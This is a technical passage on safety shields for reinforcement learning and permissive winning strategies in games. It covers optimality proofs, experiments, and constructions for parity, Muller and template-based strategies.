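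A shield optimises over a longer period only if its designer makes that an explicit goal. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) distinguishes between shields that minimise deviation from the system's output at each step and shields that minimise it over a horizon of H steps. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) assigns a penalty to interference, for example 1 for each changed action, and weighs it against a measure of performance. In its example, a shield for a city's traffic lights, that measure is the cars' total waiting time. Such a shield may overrule a safe decision because traffic is unusually heavy in one direction, which a minimally interfering safety shield would never do.

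## What does a learner gain from a maximally permissive shield?

A shield built from the maximally permissive strategy rules out only unsafe policies, so a learner using it can still get as much reward as the best safe policy allows. This holds for any reward function, including one the designer did not know when building the shield. It does not guarantee that the learner will find that policy quickly, and experimental results on this are mixed.

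### Why the best safe policy survives

The argument uses strong safety and strong permissiveness, the two guarantees from the previous section. Let V(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π. Every shielded policy is safe, so none can earn more than the best safe one. The shield leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best of them earns the same with the shield as without it. Together, these give

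max { V(Sh(π)) : π any policy } = max { V(π) : π safe }.

Neither guarantee mentions the reward, so the equation holds for every reward function.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a version that also covers continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot. For finitely many states, the proof compares two equations. Let V(s) now be the highest reward obtainable from state s, and let A_safe(s) be the set of actions that the maximally permissive strategy allows there. The best safe policy satisfies

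V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Let φ(s, a) be the action that a post-shield carries out when the agent chooses a. The best policy under the shield satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · Σ P(s, φ(s, a), s′) · V(s′) ].

The shield keeps every allowed action and replaces every blocked action with an allowed one. So as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes exactly the values in A_safe(s), and the two maxima are equal. Each equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so the optimal values are equal in every state of W.

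The choice of replacement action therefore does not affect the best reward a learner can reach. Oh and colleagues' result is about agents that train and run with the same shield. The choice did affect the cost in the cruise-control experiment described earlier, but that agent had trained without the shield.

### What the argument assumes

The game must include exactly the outcomes that can occur. The shield may be unsafe if the game omits any of them. If the game also includes outcomes that cannot occur, the learner finds only the best policy among those that are safe in the model.

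The safety requirement must also hold for every possible outcome. Heck and colleagues show that if it tolerates a small probability of failure, a safe shield may have to exclude one of two safe policies. The excluded policy may be the one that earns more reward.

Finally, the learner must converge on the restricted problem. Oh and colleagues assume that every episode starts in W, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the shield changes over time. Under these assumptions, the usual convergence proofs still apply if the learner explores enough. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the learner generally needs to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For example, if the learner observes only that the coffee machine from an earlier section is "busy", it cannot distinguish the states where the shield allows grinding from those where the shield blocks it.

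The shield also has to stay in place after training. If the agent chooses a blocked action and receives the reward for the replacement action, it has no reason to stop choosing the blocked one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in a version of the game Snake, policies trained with a shield and then run without it performed clearly worse, and violated safety more often, than policies trained without a shield.

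A designer can penalize choices that the shield blocks. This does not change the best reachable reward, because the best safe policy never makes such a choice. The penalty may still change which policy a particular learner finds, as an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues shows below.

### What a stricter shield loses

The car from the earlier sections starts at distance 5 and speed 1, on a road that never pushes it. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches distance 1. Under the maximally permissive shield, it can choose speeds 2, 1 and 1, which take it to distances 3, 2 and 1 in three rounds. A shield that forbids speed 2 is just as safe, but the car then needs four rounds. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the maximally permissive shield and 0.9⁴ = 0.656 under the stricter one. The stricter shield therefore causes a 10% loss that more training cannot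 recover.

With a different reward function, the same restriction may not lower the agent's reward. An agent rewarded for saving fuel might never drive at speed 2 anyway. A stricter shield that seems harmless on one task can therefore reduce reward on another.

If a safe, memoryless shield is stricter than necessary, there is a reward function for which it lowers the best return a learner can achieve. Suppose the shield blocks an action a in a state s where the maximally permissive strategy allows it, and some safe policy can reach s. Let the reward be 1 for taking a in s and 0 otherwise. The best safe policy then gets a positive return, while every policy under the stricter shield gets zero. A designer who does not know the reward in advance can avoid this risk only by allowing every safe action.

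### Learning an unknown reward inside the strategy

Wen and colleagues used this idea in 2015, before Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning. They consider a robot whose rules are known in advance, while its operator's preferences become known only through the rewards it receives. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a winning multi-strategy for the rules, and the maximally permissive one if possible.
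2. Remove every move that the multi-strategy forbids from the game. If the multi-strategy uses memory, make the memory part of the state.
3. Let a reinforcement learning algorithm find the best strategy in the remaining game.
4. Translate the result back into a strategy for the original game.

After the second step, every possible play obeys the rules, so the learner can ignore them. For the third step, Wen and colleagues use maximin-Q learning. Like ordinary Q-learning, it estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, but on the assumption that the environment makes the worst moves for the learner. The learned strategy maximises the reward the robot is sure to get, rather than the expected reward.

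Wen and colleagues proved a worst-case version, for finite games, of the claim that safety filtering need not reduce the reward a learner finally reaches. Their theorem covers rules that restrict the initial state and each single step, such as "never move into the other robot's cell". For these rules, their method finds the best of all winning strategies. Their proof came before the one that Oh and colleagues describe as the first proof of the claim.

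In the first experiment, two robots take turns moving on a square grid. The learner controls one of them, which must never collide with the other and earns a reward of 1 whenever the two are diagonal to each other. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that needs at least k moves to reach such a position can earn at most 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9). On a 4-by-4 grid it never needs more than three moves, so the limits are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learned values converged to exactly these limits, which confirms that the strategy was optimal. Learning took 16 seconds on a laptop. On a 10-by-10 grid it took about 13 minutes and 15.6 million iterations, after five minutes computing the maximally permissive strategy.

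### Experiments that vary how much the shield allows

Measuring the value of permissiveness requires comparing equally safe shields that differ in how much they allow, with the same learner and reward. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close. On a 3-by-3 grid, the robot must avoid collisions as before and must also visit one of two opposite corners again and again. This second rule is a liveness requirement, so the researchers replaced it with a deadline: a counter records the robot's moves since its last corner visit and must stay below a limit. Each limit gives a safety game with its own maximally permissive strategy, and a higher limit allows everything a lower one does and more.

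| Counter limit | Highest learned reward | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 330,000 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 550,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 830,000 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 1,720,000 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 5,340,000 |

From the first row to the last, the reward rises by 22% and the number of iterations grows 28-fold. The returns diminish, since raising the limit from 14 to 20 triples the number of iterations but adds less than 2% to the reward, which can never exceed 10.

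The table overstates how much the extra choices slow down learning, because the counter is part of the state and a higher limit also gives the learner more states to explore. A smaller game does not guarantee a good tradeoff between learning time and reward. Wen and colleagues also tried a memoryless multi-strategy for the original rule, without a counter. Learning with it took 200,000 iterations, about as many as with a limit of 4, but the reward was only 5.74.

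A more recent comparison comes from Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shields tolerate some risk, so the optimality argument does not apply to them. Normally, such a shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. One version uses the true probabilities of the environment. The other estimates them from the agent's experience and assumes the worst wherever data are scarce. In an environment called Gravity, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The results are averages over 100 training runs:

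| Shield in Gravity | Reward of final policy | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Based on true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Based on estimated probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The two shielded agents are about equally safe, but the one with the more cautious, estimated shield earns less than half as much reward. Excess caution probably explains much of the gap, but some of it may arise because the agent has to adapt each time the estimated shield changes during training. In an aircraft environment, the agent with the estimated shield instead earned slightly more than the one with the exact shield, by taking slightly more risk.

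Brorholt and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the estimated shield looks. In Gravity, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced the probability of an unsafe episode from 47.1% to 1.5%, and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. This shows how much reward the agent gives up for safety, but because permissiveness and safety changed together, it does not show the value of permissiveness at a fixed level of safety.

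### Shielded and unshielded agents

Most experiments compare an agent that has a shield with one that has none, so they do not isolate the effect of permissiveness. Adding a shield changes which states the agent visits, how often its episodes end in a crash, and sometimes how it updates its estimates. A much stricter shield might bring the same benefits.

Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first such comparisons in reinforcement learning. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or, in one of them, a moving opponent. Shielded agents tended to learn faster, but they also received more information per step. When the shield corrected an action, the agent updated its estimates for at least two actions, and for up to four if it had submitted a ranked list of three. In the grid with the opponent, only the agent that submitted three actions and received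 no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. Agents that submitted one action or received penalties settled on worse paths, although the best path was open to them too.

The shield sped up learning in two of the other three experiments. A simulated car with a shield learned more quickly to drive around a block and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In the video game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations of this rule without changing the agent's performance.

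Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded agents in two grid worlds, averaging results over five runs. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. Shields with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava. In the second, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shield allowed no risk, so it permitted exactly what the maximally permissive strategy permits. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary reliably and its reward stayed low.

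Oh and colleagues tested a simulated car on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five training runs for each method. In one task the car had to follow a circle quickly without crossing the surrounding walls, and in the other it had to reach a goal among pillars. Their most reliable filter simulates each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and blocks the action if the car would not stop safely. With this filter, the car committed no violations in either task. In the circle task, the filtered agent learned much faster than the unfiltered one and ended with a higher reward. In the goal task, the filter sped up learning less, probably because the direct route was often safe anyway.

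The unfiltered agent earned a lower final reward on the circle because it had not found the best policy. The filter did not make a better policy possible, since every safe policy was also open to the unfiltered agent. The experiment is not an exact test of the theorem, because the filter relied on a neural network's approximation of how to keep the car safe and may have blocked some harmless actions.

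### Can fewer allowed actions speed up learning?

The optimality argument does not cover learning speed, and a learner with fewer actions has less to try. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, recommend blocking both unsafe actions and actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. They call an action "permissible" if it is not known to be suboptimal, which is unrelated to the permissiveness of a multi-strategy. A shield that also blocks safe but non-permissible actions is less permissive in the multi-strategy sense.

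They tested hand-written rules of this kind on three tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the shield blocks actions that would tip a falling pole further. The shielded agent reached the best performance within 200 episodes, while an unshielded one had not done so after 500. In a lane-keeping task, the shielded agent needed 40 episodes, while the unshielded one struggled to find a solution. In the game *FlappyBird*, the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750.

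Politowicz and colleagues also compared their method with a shield computed from a safety game, and theirs reached better final performance on all three tasks. The comparison does not show that blocking more actions was the reason, because the two setups differed in other ways. When the safety-game shield replaced an action, the learner credited the reward to the action it had originally chosen, whereas with their own method it credited the action that was carried out. The researchers partly attribute the safety-game shield's poor results to this difference. In lane keeping, the agent with the safety-game shield also had only five steering actions, while the other could steer continuously.

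Still, blocking useless actions can plausibly help, and it is compatible with the optimality argument because removing an action that no optimal policy needs leaves the best reward unchanged. It is hard to know which actions these are, since that depends on the reward. In the car example, forbidding speed 2 might speed up learning for an agent that should save fuel, but it makes the best policy impossible for one that should reach distance 1 quickly.

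Blocking too much can also slow learning or stop it early. Brorholt and colleagues compared agents whose random exploratory actions had to obey the estimated shield with agents that could explore outside it. In two of the five environments, the restricted agents missed better routes. The shield blocked actions for which it had little data, so the agents could never collect the data that might have shown those actions to be safe. A shield computed from a correct game does not have this problem, because it does not need the agent's experience to determine what is safe.

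A learner can learn faster by also using information about the actions the shield blocks, and this doesn't require a stricter shield. In the Snake experiments of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, some agents also updated their estimates for blocked actions, using a reward of −100, without ever carrying out those actions. They learned faster than agents that updated their estimates only for the actions they took. A designer can use this method with a maximally permissive shield, and can add task-specific restrictions on top that are easy to remove when the reward changes.

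## What happens when the objective goes beyond safety?

Every safety game that the controller can win has a greatest winning strategy, one that subsumes all the others. But most tasks also require the controller to get something done, and such liveness requirements usually have no greatest winning strategy. Most proposed substitutes replace the liveness requirement with a stricter safety requirement and use the greatest winning strategy for that safety requirement.

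### A robot that may wait

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a depot. In each round it can wait or drive to its destination, where it then stays. Driving always succeeds. The robot wins if it eventually arrives, so it can wait any finite number of rounds and still win, but it loses if it waits forever.

No winning multi-strategy allows all the winning plays. If a multi-strategy always allowed another wait, the robot could wait forever, so the multi-strategy would not be winning. A winning multi-strategy must therefore forbid further waiting after some number n of waits, which rules out the winning play in which the robot waits n + 1 times and then drives. Zhu and De Giacomo used essentially this argument in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2022) to prove that even the requirement "eventually b" has no greatest winning strategy, although the controller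 alone decides when b happens.

The example does not even have a maximal winning multi-strategy, meaning one that no other winning multi-strategy exceeds in permissiveness. Whatever n is, a designer can allow one more wait and then require the robot to drive. The new multi-strategy still wins and is strictly more permissive.

This also affects learning. In a safety game, the maximally permissive shield keeps the best safe policy available, but there may be no best policy that satisfies a liveness requirement. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each round it waits, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Waiting n times earns (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9), which is 6.51 for 10 waits, 8.78 for 20 and 9.85 for 40. Each further wait earns more, but only a robot that never arrives earns the full 10. Any shield that makes the robot arrive must eventually end the waiting, and a shield that ended it later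 would allow a higher reward.

### Why only safety games have a greatest strategy

Bernet and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a game has a greatest winning strategy, that strategy is to stay in the winning region W, and one can relabel the game as a safety game with the same greatest strategy. Their proof covers games in which the winner depends only on what happens infinitely often, so the start of a play does not matter. The robot's task is such a game because the robot never leaves its destination.

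One rule allows an action exactly when all its possible successors lie in W. If the controller wins every play that this rule allows, marking all states outside W as bad turns the game into a safety game, and the rule is its greatest winning strategy.

Otherwise the rule allows some play P that the controller loses. The proof then shows in four steps that no greatest winning strategy exists:

1. Take any strategy σ that wins from every state in W.
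2. For each number n, let σₙ be the strategy that follows P for n steps and then switches to σ. If the environment leaves P earlier, σₙ switches at that moment.
3. Each σₙ wins. The token is still in W at the moment of the switch, σ wins from there, and the steps before the switch do not affect the result.
4. Suppose a multi-strategy τ subsumes every σₙ. Then τ allows every finite beginning of P, so it allows P itself. Since the controller loses P, τ is not winning.

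In the robot example, P is endless waiting, σ is to drive at once, and σₙ is to wait n times and then drive.

The fourth step depends on the limitation noted earlier, that a multi-strategy that allows every finite beginning of a play also allows the whole play. With a liveness objective, the multi-strategy can therefore allow a losing play, such as waiting forever, because after any finite wait the play could still reach the destination.

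An engineer can still compute W for a liveness objective and build a shield that keeps the agent there. The agent then never enters a state from which the environment could prevent success, but the shield does not make the agent succeed. The depot and the destination are both in W, so the shield would let the robot wait forever. Bernet and colleagues similarly note that marking the states outside W as bad turns any game into a safety game with the same winning region, but that the greatest strategy of the new game may allow plays that the controller loses in the original one.

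### Setting a deadline

"Arrive within k rounds" is a safety requirement, so it has a greatest winning strategy once the state records how many rounds have passed. For k = 5, this strategy lets the robot wait in the first four rounds and makes it drive in the fifth. For k = 6, it allows one more wait. The earlier grid-world experiment, in which a robot had to keep returning to a corner, used the same method.

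Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues point out in *Stability in Graphs and Games* (2016) that many objectives without a greatest strategy have one once the designer adds a time bound. These include reaching a goal and mean-payoff objectives, which require the average reward over an infinite play to be high enough. A controller could perform poorly for any finite period and still meet a mean-payoff objective, so no finite record can violate it. The researchers therefore study averages over windows of fixed length, as in a factory that should produce between 1,500 and 1,800 gadgets every week.

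The construction adds memory that stores how much the factory has produced in each open window. A state is bad if a window closes there with a total outside the limits. Eliminating lost states in the usual way then gives a multi-strategy that allows exactly the strategies that meet the requirement. Another algorithm can search the restricted game for the strategy with the best long-run average.

The memory this takes depends heavily on how much the windows overlap. Suppose the factory makes at most 300 gadgets a day and each window lasts seven days. If a new window starts once a week, the researchers' formula gives an upper bound of 7 · 2,100 = 14,700 memory values. If a new window starts every day, seven windows are open at once and the bound is 7 · 2,100⁷, or about 10²⁴. Brázdil and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable, because the problem is PSPACE-hard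 even when all the numbers involved are small. (PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.)

### Two multi-strategies and a duty to switch

Zhu and De Giacomo found an exact description of all winning strategies that needs no deadline. Their requirements are formulas in LTLf, a logic for tasks that end after finitely many steps. They translate a formula into a game in which the controller has to reach a goal state, and then compute two multi-strategies:

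- The deferring strategy allows every action that keeps the token in W. It allows everything once the token has reached a goal.
- The non-deferring strategy allows only actions that bring the token closer to a goal. The distance of a state is the number of rounds within which the controller can force the token to a goal from there.

A strategy wins if and only if it always chooses actions that the deferring strategy allows and, in every play, from some point on chooses only actions that the non-deferring strategy allows. At the depot, the deferring strategy allows the robot to wait or drive, while the non-deferring one allows it only to drive. The robot may follow the deferring strategy for any finite number of steps, but it must then switch to the non-deferring one.

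The description takes little extra time to compute. An algorithm that looks for a single winning strategy already finds the non-deferring strategy, and the deferring one can be computed from W alone. On 391 benchmark problems, Zhu and De Giacomo found that computing both took only slightly longer than computing one ordinary strategy.

The agent must eventually switch, but this is also a liveness requirement, so a shield can never detect a violation. Even after a thousand waits, the robot may still drive later. An engineer can either trust the agent to switch eventually or force it to switch at a fixed time, which again imposes a deadline.

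### Subsuming the memoryless strategies

Bernet and colleagues keep to a single multi-strategy but require it to subsume fewer strategies. They call a winning strategy "permissive" if it subsumes every memoryless winning strategy, rather than every winning strategy.

They study parity games, in which each state has a number called its priority. The controller wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some authors use the largest instead.) In the robot example, the destination could have priority 0 and the depot priority 1. The robot wins if it arrives, because every state from then on has priority 0, and loses if it waits at the depot forever, because the priority is then always 1. With more priorities, parity games can express every requirement that can be written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how systems should behave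 over time.

Memoryless strategies are a natural choice here because a controller that can win a parity game can always win it without memory. The set of memoryless winning strategies may also have a greatest member when the set of all winning strategies does not. For example, the robot's only memoryless winning strategy is to drive at once, because a memoryless multi-strategy that allows waiting once allows it forever.

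In other games, no single memoryless winning strategy subsumes all the others. For example, in the earlier game with positions A, B and C, the controller loses if the token keeps returning to C forever. One memoryless winning strategy forbids only the move from A to C, and another forbids only the move from B to A. A winning strategy that subsumes both needs memory.

### Counting odd priorities

The construction by Bernet and colleagues adds counters that record how often the token has visited states with odd priorities. Let n_p be the number of states with priority p. For each odd p there is a counter m_p, which starts at 0 and can rise to n_p. When the token leaves a state with priority p, the counters change as follows:

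- If p is even, all counters for priorities greater than p return to 0.
- If p is odd and m_p is below n_p, then m_p rises by 1 and all counters for greater priorities return to 0.
- If p is odd and m_p has already reached n_p, the counter for the next smaller odd priority rises instead, and all counters for greater priorities return to 0. If that counter is also full, the increase passes on to the next one.
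- If no counter has room for the increase, the counters overflow. An overflow is permanent.

The counters work like the digits of an odometer, with the counter for priority 1 as the leading digit. Visiting an odd priority increases the reading, and visiting an even priority resets the counters for larger odd priorities to 0.

Each state of the new game pairs an original state with a reading of the counters, and the bad states are those where a counter has overflowed. This is a safety game, so it has a greatest winning strategy. In the original game, that strategy becomes a multi-strategy that uses the counters as its memory. Bernet and colleagues prove that this multi-strategy wins and that it subsumes every memoryless winning strategy.

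It wins because every losing play causes an overflow. In a losing play, the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is some odd p. Eventually the token visits no priority smaller than p, so only a carry can set m_p or the counters before it back to 0, and a carry increases an earlier digit. The number these digits form therefore rises with each visit to priority p until it overflows.

The strategy subsumes every memoryless winning strategy because no memoryless winning strategy causes an overflow. An overflow requires a play that visits states with some odd priority p at least n_p + 1 times without visiting a state of smaller priority in between. Only n_p states have priority p, so the token would visit one of them twice, completing a loop whose smallest priority is p. A memoryless multi-strategy that allows this loop once allows the token to repeat it forever, in which case the controller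 would lose and the multi-strategy would not be winning.

### One pass through C

In the game with A, B and C, position C has priority 1 and the others have priority 2. Only one state has an odd priority, so there is a single counter with a maximum of 1. Nothing ever resets it, because no priority is smaller than 1. The counter therefore records whether the token has passed through C. The greatest strategy of the safety game allows these moves:

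| Position | Before the token has passed through C | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | to B or C | to B |
| B | to A or B | to A or B |
| C | to B | lost |

The token may pass through C once. After that, the strategy forbids only the move from A to C, because a second pass would make the counter overflow.

This strategy allows more plays than the two memoryless ones together. For example, the token can go from A through C and B back to A, and then alternate between A and B forever. Each memoryless strategy forbids one of the moves in this play. Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012) observe in *Down the Borel Hierarchy* that, in general, the construction subsumes every winning strategy that stays within the limits on visits to odd priorities, whether or not it uses memory.

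The depot is the only state with priority 1, so under the same construction the robot may spend only one round there and must drive immediately. The guarantee covers all memoryless winning strategies, but here there is only one.

### Time and storage

The safety game can be much larger than the original. If a game has n states, the number of pairs without an overflow is

n · (n₁ + 1) · (n₃ + 1) · … · (n_q + 1),

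where q is the largest odd priority. With 60 states spread evenly over six priorities, each of the three counters has 11 possible values, and the safety game has 60 · 11³ = 79,860 such pairs. With 200 states spread evenly over 20 priorities, there are ten counters and about 5 trillion pairs.

Bernet and colleagues avoid storing all these pairs by keeping only M(v), the highest counter reading with which the controller can win from state v. This is enough because a lower reading leaves more room before an overflow, so the controller can also win from v with any reading below M(v). The strategy allows a move from v to v′ exactly when the reading after the move is at most M(v′).

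In the example, M(A) and M(B) are 1 and M(C) is 0. A token at A may move to C if its reading is 0, but not if it is 1, because 1 is greater than M(C).

The algorithm finds these values by starting every state at the highest possible reading. It then repeatedly picks a state whose value is too high given the values of its successors and lowers that value, until no such state remains. States from which the controller cannot win end up with a special value below all readings. For n states and d different priorities, the algorithm takes time O(n^(d/2+1)) and space O(nd log n). The space is modest, but the time grows exponentially with d.

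In 2002 these bounds matched the best known ones for the simpler problem of finding the states from which the controller can win. The algorithm was the same one Marcin Jurdziński had published for that problem in 2000. Bernet and colleagues showed that it also computes a permissive strategy.

In 2017, *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, by Calude, Jain and colleagues, gave a faster algorithm for finding the winner of a parity game, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists algorithms of this kind for parity, mean-payoff and stochastic games.

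Bernet and colleagues left open whether a permissive strategy could use less memory. They noted that if polynomial-size memory were enough, parity games could be solved in polynomial time.

### The choice of bound

The construction works with any limits at least as high as the numbers n_p, and higher limits allow more behaviors. If the counter for C can rise to 5, the token may pass through C five times. There is no best limit, because any limit can be raised, and removing it would let the token pass through C forever. Bernet and colleagues mention that a designer could also ask for a strategy that subsumes all winning strategies with a fixed memory size. Such a strategy allows more behaviors than the memoryless version, but the designer must choose a memory size instead of a limit.

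The limits also depend on how the designer models the game. Suppose someone adds a fourth position with priority 1 that the token can never reach. The possible plays stay the same, but n₁ rises from 1 to 2, and the standard construction now lets the token pass through C twice. In a safety game, adding an unreachable position doesn't change which behaviours the greatest strategy allows from the existing positions.

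A shield for a liveness requirement can therefore be the most permissive one only relative to a bound. It may block moves that exceed the bound but could still win the original game. For example, when the shield stops the token from entering C a second time, the agent might have won by passing through C once more and then staying at B.

### Muller games

In a Muller game, the controller wins if the set of states that the token visits infinitely often is on a given list, and the environment wins otherwise. Parity games are a special case. Winning a Muller game can require memory, so a strategy that subsumes all the memoryless winning strategies could be of little use.

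Neider and colleagues illustrate this with a left, a middle and a right state. From the middle, the controller moves a token left or right. On either side, the environment can keep the token there or send it back to the middle. The controller wins if the token visits both sides infinitely often or eventually stays on one side forever. It loses if the token keeps moving between the middle and the same side. A controller without memory cannot win from the middle, because it always makes the same choice there and the environment can send the token back each time. A controller that alternates between left and right wins.

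Neider and colleagues define permissiveness for such games using scores, which Robert McNaughton introduced. The score of a set of states is the number of times the token has visited the whole set since it was last in a state outside the set. If the token goes from the middle to the left, stays there for one more round and returns to the middle, the set of left and middle has a score of 2, because the first two positions complete the set and the next two complete it again. If the token then moves right, the score drops to 0.

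The environment wins a play only if the score of one of its sets grows without limit. McNaughton proved that a controller that can win can also keep all these scores below a very large fixed bound. John Fearnley and Martin Zimmermann later reduced the bound to 2 for every Muller game, however large. The example shows that a bound of 1 is not always enough, because the environment can reach a score of 2 by keeping the token on the left for one extra round.

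This result turns every Muller game into a safety game in which a state is bad if one of the environment's sets has reached a score of 3. The greatest winning strategy of the safety game then gives a finite-memory multi-strategy for the Muller game. This multi-strategy subsumes every strategy that keeps the environment's scores at 2 or below, and Neider and colleagues define a permissive strategy for Muller games as one with this property.

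In the example, the safety game has 23 states. If the token starts in the middle, the resulting strategy lets the controller choose either side the first time, but the controller must then alternate. With a threshold of 4 instead of 3, it could choose the same side twice in a row. As in parity games, a higher threshold always allows more behavior, and without a threshold the controller could choose the same side forever and lose.

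For a game with n states, the safety game has at most about (n!)³ states. This bound is about 1.7 million for five states and 5 · 10¹⁹ for ten.

### A general recipe

Neider and colleagues generalise the method to other objectives. The designer chooses a set L of acceptable histories that a finite automaton can recognise. L must meet two conditions:

- If every finite beginning of a play is in L, the controller wins the play.
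- From every state in W, the controller has a strategy that keeps the history in L.

Keeping the history in L is a safety requirement, so it has a greatest winning strategy, one that subsumes every strategy that keeps the history in L. The first condition ensures that this strategy also wins the original game, and the second ensures that it wins from every state in W.

Suppose the token must visit certain goal states again and again, and there are k other states. If the controller can win, it can do so while spending at most k steps outside the goal states between visits, so L can contain the histories that respect this limit. In a request-response game, the controller must eventually answer every request. With r types of request and n states, a controller that can win can answer each request within n · r · 2^(r+1) steps. For ten states and two types of request, that is 160 steps. If a designer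 uses this bound as a deadline, the controller can still win from every state where it could win without one. A shorter deadline might make winning impossible from some of those states.

The recipe makes the objective stricter, so it does not contradict the proof that only safety games have a greatest winning strategy. Some plays that win the original game lose the safety game, such as one where the answer to a request arrives a step after the deadline. Neider and colleagues explain that no method of this kind can preserve the winner of every play. The Borel hierarchy ranks sets of infinite plays by complexity, and the winning plays of a Muller game are generally at a higher level than those of a safety game. Adding finite memory to the states cannot remove this difference.

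Other approaches don't use such a bound. Strategy templates describe many winning strategies through local rules on actions, but *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) gives an example of a winning strategy that its template excludes. Bouyer and colleagues instead measure how permissive a strategy is by the average number or weight of the moves it blocks.

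## Can local rules describe many winning strategies for liveness objectives?

Local rules can describe infinitely many winning strategies for a liveness objective, though usually not all of them. A strategy template puts conditions on whole infinite plays, whereas a multi-strategy can only forbid moves at particular steps. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) shows how to compute such templates for every parity objective.

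### Three kinds of rule

A template has three parts:

- Unsafe actions, which the controller must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often in any play.
- Live-groups, which are sets of actions. If a play visits a state where some action of the group is available infinitely often, the controller must take at least one action of the group infinitely often.

Each rule is about an action in a particular state, so waiting at the depot and waiting at the destination count as different actions. A strategy follows the template if all its plays obey the rules.

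For the delivery robot that may wait at its depot but must eventually drive, the template is a single live-group that contains only "drive". The robot may wait for any finite number of rounds, but not forever. The strategies that follow this template are exactly the winning strategies, a set that no multi-strategy can describe exactly.

The robot can wait any finite number of times without breaking the rule, so a shield based on a template needs an additional mechanism to make the robot eventually drive.

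### A template for a robot that must keep recharging

Suppose a warehouse robot has to visit its charger again and again. It can take these actions:

| Place | Action | Where it can lead | Rule in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | leave | hall | none |
| Hall | ramp | charger | charging group |
| Hall | corridor | charger, or back to the hall if it is crowded | none |
| Hall | go to yard | yard | none |
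| Hall | go to store | store | none |
| Yard | gate | charger | charging group |
| Yard | go back | hall | none |
| Store | return | hall | return group |
| Store | wait | store | none |
| Store | stairs | hall, or a stairwell with no way out | unsafe |

The last column comes from a backward search that starts at the charger:

1. Compute the winning region W and mark every action that might leave it as unsafe. Here W is everything except the stairwell, and only the stairs are unsafe.
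2. Start a collection that contains the goal states. Add any state from which every remaining action leads into the collection, whatever the environment does.
3. Find the states outside the collection where the controller has an action that is certain to lead into it. These actions form a live-group. Add the states to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the collection contains all of W.

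The ramp and the gate always lead to the charger, so they form the charging group. The corridor is not in the group because a crowd can send the robot back. The hall and the yard are now in the collection, and "return" always leads from the store to the hall, so "return" forms its own group.

Every strategy that follows this template wins. If the robot is in the store infinitely often, the return group makes it go back to the hall infinitely often. From the charger it can only go to the hall. The robot is therefore in the hall or the yard infinitely often in every play, and the charging group then makes it take the ramp or the gate infinitely often.

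The ramp and the gate share a group because the robot needs only one of them. It may pass through the hall every day and always recharge through the gate. Separate rules for the two actions would forbid this. The template also lets the robot wait one round on its first visit to the store, two on its second and so on, although these waits would eventually exceed any fixed deadline.

### What the templates guarantee and what they omit

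Anand and colleagues prove that every strategy that follows a template computed by their algorithm wins from every state in W. For a game with n states and m moves, the algorithm takes O(m) time for safety and O(nm) for visiting a goal infinitely often. For a parity objective with priorities up to d, it takes O(n^(d+O(1))), the same as Zielonka's algorithm, a standard recursive method for solving parity games. In the worst case, describing infinitely many strategies therefore takes no more time than finding one with the standard algorithm.

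A single strategy is also easy to extract from a template. The program deletes the unsafe and co-live actions, and the controller then cycles through the remaining actions in each state.

For a safety objective, the template consists only of unsafe actions and is the same as the maximally permissive strategy. For liveness, it may exclude some winning strategies. For example, the warehouse robot could always try the corridor first and take the ramp only after a crowd sends it back. This strategy wins because the robot recharges on every trip. But if the corridor is always clear, the robot is in the hall infinitely often and never takes the ramp or the gate, which violates the template. Anand and colleagues give a similar example.

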